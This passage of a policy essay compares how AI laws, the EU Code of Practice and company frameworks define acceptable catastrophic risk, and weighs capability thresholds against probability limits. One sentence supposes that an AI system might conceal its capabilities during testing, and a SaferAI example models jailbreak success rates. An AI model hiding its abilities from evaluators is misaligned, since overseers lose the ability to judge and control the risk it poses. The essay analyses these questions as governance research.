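These safeguards make it harder for a rising baseline to obscure the total risk. But the ceiling in research ethics was meant to prevent weighing risks against benefits without an upper limit on risk, and few benefits sound larger than those of advanced AI. In most cases, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the benefits are large enough. The policy requires outside review only in some cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

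The argument about competitors also does not explain the lack of a number. A company that cannot keep the industry's risk down alone could still say how much risk it thinks the industry should create. Anthropic also says it leaves its recommendations flexible because AI is changing too fast to specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. That is a good reason not to commit to particular tests, but the amount of risk people should have to bear does not obviously depend on which tests are available.

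### Laws, bills and the EU Code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no limit on how probable such a catastrophe may be. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its exposure to these fines by committing to less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

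New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. "Unreasonable" at least implies a limit on probability, but a court would have had to decide what the limit was. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

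In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code requires each company to define its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and send this framework to the EU's AI Office. An official who thinks a company has accepted too much risk can challenge its reasoning but has no common numerical limit to apply.

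By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI bills or drafts, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law yet. If the government could block dangerous models, developers would no longer make the final decision, but the regulator would still need to decide how much danger is too much.

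Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This numerical limit applies to the speed of development, and the remaining risk depends on what developers discover and fix during the wait.

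Documents that define severe or catastrophic harm use very different thresholds. The table includes Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum uses for comparison, and the framework of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

| Document | How large a harm has to be |
|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
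| New York's act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems |

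The documents have different purposes, so their thresholds can reasonably differ. A law on what companies must report should probably have a lower threshold than a policy on when to stop. Even so, an attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but fall short of severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

### The proposals and the three criticisms

The next table applies the three criticisms of an everyday baseline to each type of proposal. Its verdicts are inferences, because the proposals were not written with these criticisms in mind.

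| Proposal | Acceptable level of risk | Does it define who is exposed? | Does it limit total and catastrophic harm? | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limits (Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues) | A form for the limit, with examples | Only if the scenario does | Yes, if a regulator sets one limit for all developers | On the limit, but probably not on the estimate |
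| Engineering standards (*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*) | Considerably lower than for a skyscraper | Everyone, in the case of extinction | Catastrophic harm, but with no total across models | On the limit once someone picks a standard, but probably not on the estimate |
| Berkeley's recommendations | An increase over a base case, with safety margins | Partly, through harms such as discrimination | They consider combined effects but set no overall cap | Only with the same base case |
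| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No probability | No | They address catastrophes one model at a time | On some capabilities, but not on whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic | Whatever the benefits justify | No | Only through recommendations to the industry | Probably not |
| California's and New York's laws | No probability | No | They cover large incidents but set no total | On the size of a past harm, but not on a future risk |
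| EU Code of Practice | Each company decides | Each company decides | No common limit | Probably not |
| US bills and Amodei's plan | A regulator would decide | A regulator would decide | A regulator could impose one | It depends on the regulator's standards |

Population relativity is less of a problem for most of these proposals than for an everyday baseline. For example, California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is the same in a dangerous country as in a safe one.

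The same problem arises when the threshold is an amount of money. A cyberattack that destroyed 2,000 houses worth $600,000 each would cause $1.2 billion in damage and exceed the $1 billion threshold. An attack that destroyed 100,000 houses worth $5,000 each would cause $500 million in damage and fall below it, although it would leave fifty times as many families homeless.

Company frameworks also describe attackers in much more detail than victims. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes people with an undergraduate science degree from a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent doctoral graduates. This helps testers decide what assistance to look for in a model's answers. But if an attack could spread anywhere, the people at risk include billions who will never use the model, and the frameworks do not explain what would justify exposing them.

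Everyday baselines and company frameworks have opposite weaknesses on aggregation. An everyday baseline limits each individual's risk, so it can permit a small chance of killing everyone. Company frameworks concentrate on such catastrophes and leave out harms that add up slowly. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks are most useful for harms that are large and could be sudden or irreversible. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 8,300 people a year, one at a time, its developer might never cross a threshold for catastrophic risk.

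The Berkeley researchers came to a similar view while revising their recommendations. Their first draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, because they expected the most likely damage to come from the combined effect of many systems in important areas of life. Companies have other policies for everyday harms, so it may make sense to leave these harms out of a framework for catastrophes, but the total harm still matters to the people who bear it, whichever policy covers it.

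No company framework can limit the combined risk from all developers. The Forum calls the gradual increase in risk from many small additions "risk creep" and leaves open the choice of a common baseline. Google has said that some of its safeguards have much less social value if other companies do not adopt them. Anthropic similarly concludes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. A regulator could set one limit for all developers, much as the Dutch nuclear regulator limits the combined risk from all sources, but none of the laws or company policies above sets such a limit.

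### Evidence on whether assessors would agree

The best available evidence is an evaluation of company frameworks that the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind predate the companies' 2026 policies.

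All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and none combined severity with probability. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. Most thresholds relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift was meaningful. Two assessors could therefore run the same test on a model, get the same result, and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

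SaferAI's evaluation gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also rates developers, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI says the scores differ because it assessed only the promises in the frameworks, while the other ratings also counted factors such as published safety research. This explanation is plausible, so the gap is weak evidence that assessors would disagree about the same question.

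SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable evaluators could score the same passage differently. Several researchers reviewed the scores and worked through them until little disagreement remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the final scores don't show how often the researchers would have agreed independently. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. The study rated documents, so it did not test whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on a model. The variation among IRB chairs suggests that they might not, even if both knew the size of the risk.

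More precise thresholds would help in some cases. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly caused much of it. Two assessors might agree that the rate had doubled but disagree about the cause, since extra staff or computing power could also explain it.

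A numerical safeguard can also mislead if people do not agree on the unit. SaferAI gives the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions may succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Assessors would therefore rate the safeguard strong or weak depending on whether they counted attempts or determined attackers.

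The EU Code does not resolve such differences, because it calls for "state of the art" risk modeling methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those methods are. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that, under its own recommendations, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### The case for capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are practical because testers can already measure capabilities. A tester can find out this week whether a model gives correct instructions for a step in making a biological weapon. Nobody can measure the chance that the model will lead to a pandemic, and a company that waited for a reliable estimate might never make a decision. Two people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may still agree that a model has passed a test. The Forum adds that capability thresholds tell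 a company when to strengthen its safeguards, so it doesn't pay for them too early or add them too late. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds.

Capabilities are hard to measure. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, because attackers may put more effort into getting help from the model than the testers did. SaferAI scored five companies 0% on how well they explained how their testing methods matched those of realistic attackers. An AI system might also conceal what it can do. These problems reduce the reliability of both test results and estimates of total risk, which depend partly on the same tests.

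The more serious objection is that setting a capability threshold involves an unstated choice about risk. Campos and colleagues describe a relationship between a model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and the remaining risk. A company that chooses two of these also fixes the third.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. With the model's full help, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but the company's safeguards stop 99% of these people. If the company decides these safeguards are good enough, it has accepted about a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic each year, even if it never calculates that figure.

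The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, or 0.12 micromorts for each person in the world. That is less than a thousandth of an average American's risk on the road and less than a fifth of the US nuclear goal for prompt deaths. But the pandemic's yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 is five times the level at which British guidance treats an accident with 50 deaths as intolerable, and this pandemic would kill a million people. A reader could not see this conflict from the capability threshold alone.

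Companies could state the level of risk they accept and still use capability tests. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of carrying out a particular attack by, say, 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test. The experts could easily be wrong, but outsiders would know how much added risk the test was meant to represent and could argue that 10 points was too many.

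A company might object that publishing a number would give a false impression of precision. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* raises the related worry that regulation might encourage "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Both concerns are reasons not to let a company release a model just because its own estimate is below a limit. They are weaker reasons to keep the limit secret, since a company can state how much risk it is willing to impose even if it cannot prove it has stayed below that level.

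A public limit also makes it easier to notice when a company changes that limit. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, an organization chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risks. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, released in August, no longer included them. Outsiders could notice the change only because xAI had published the earlier thresholds. The draft was not a binding promise, and xAI may have had good reasons for the change.
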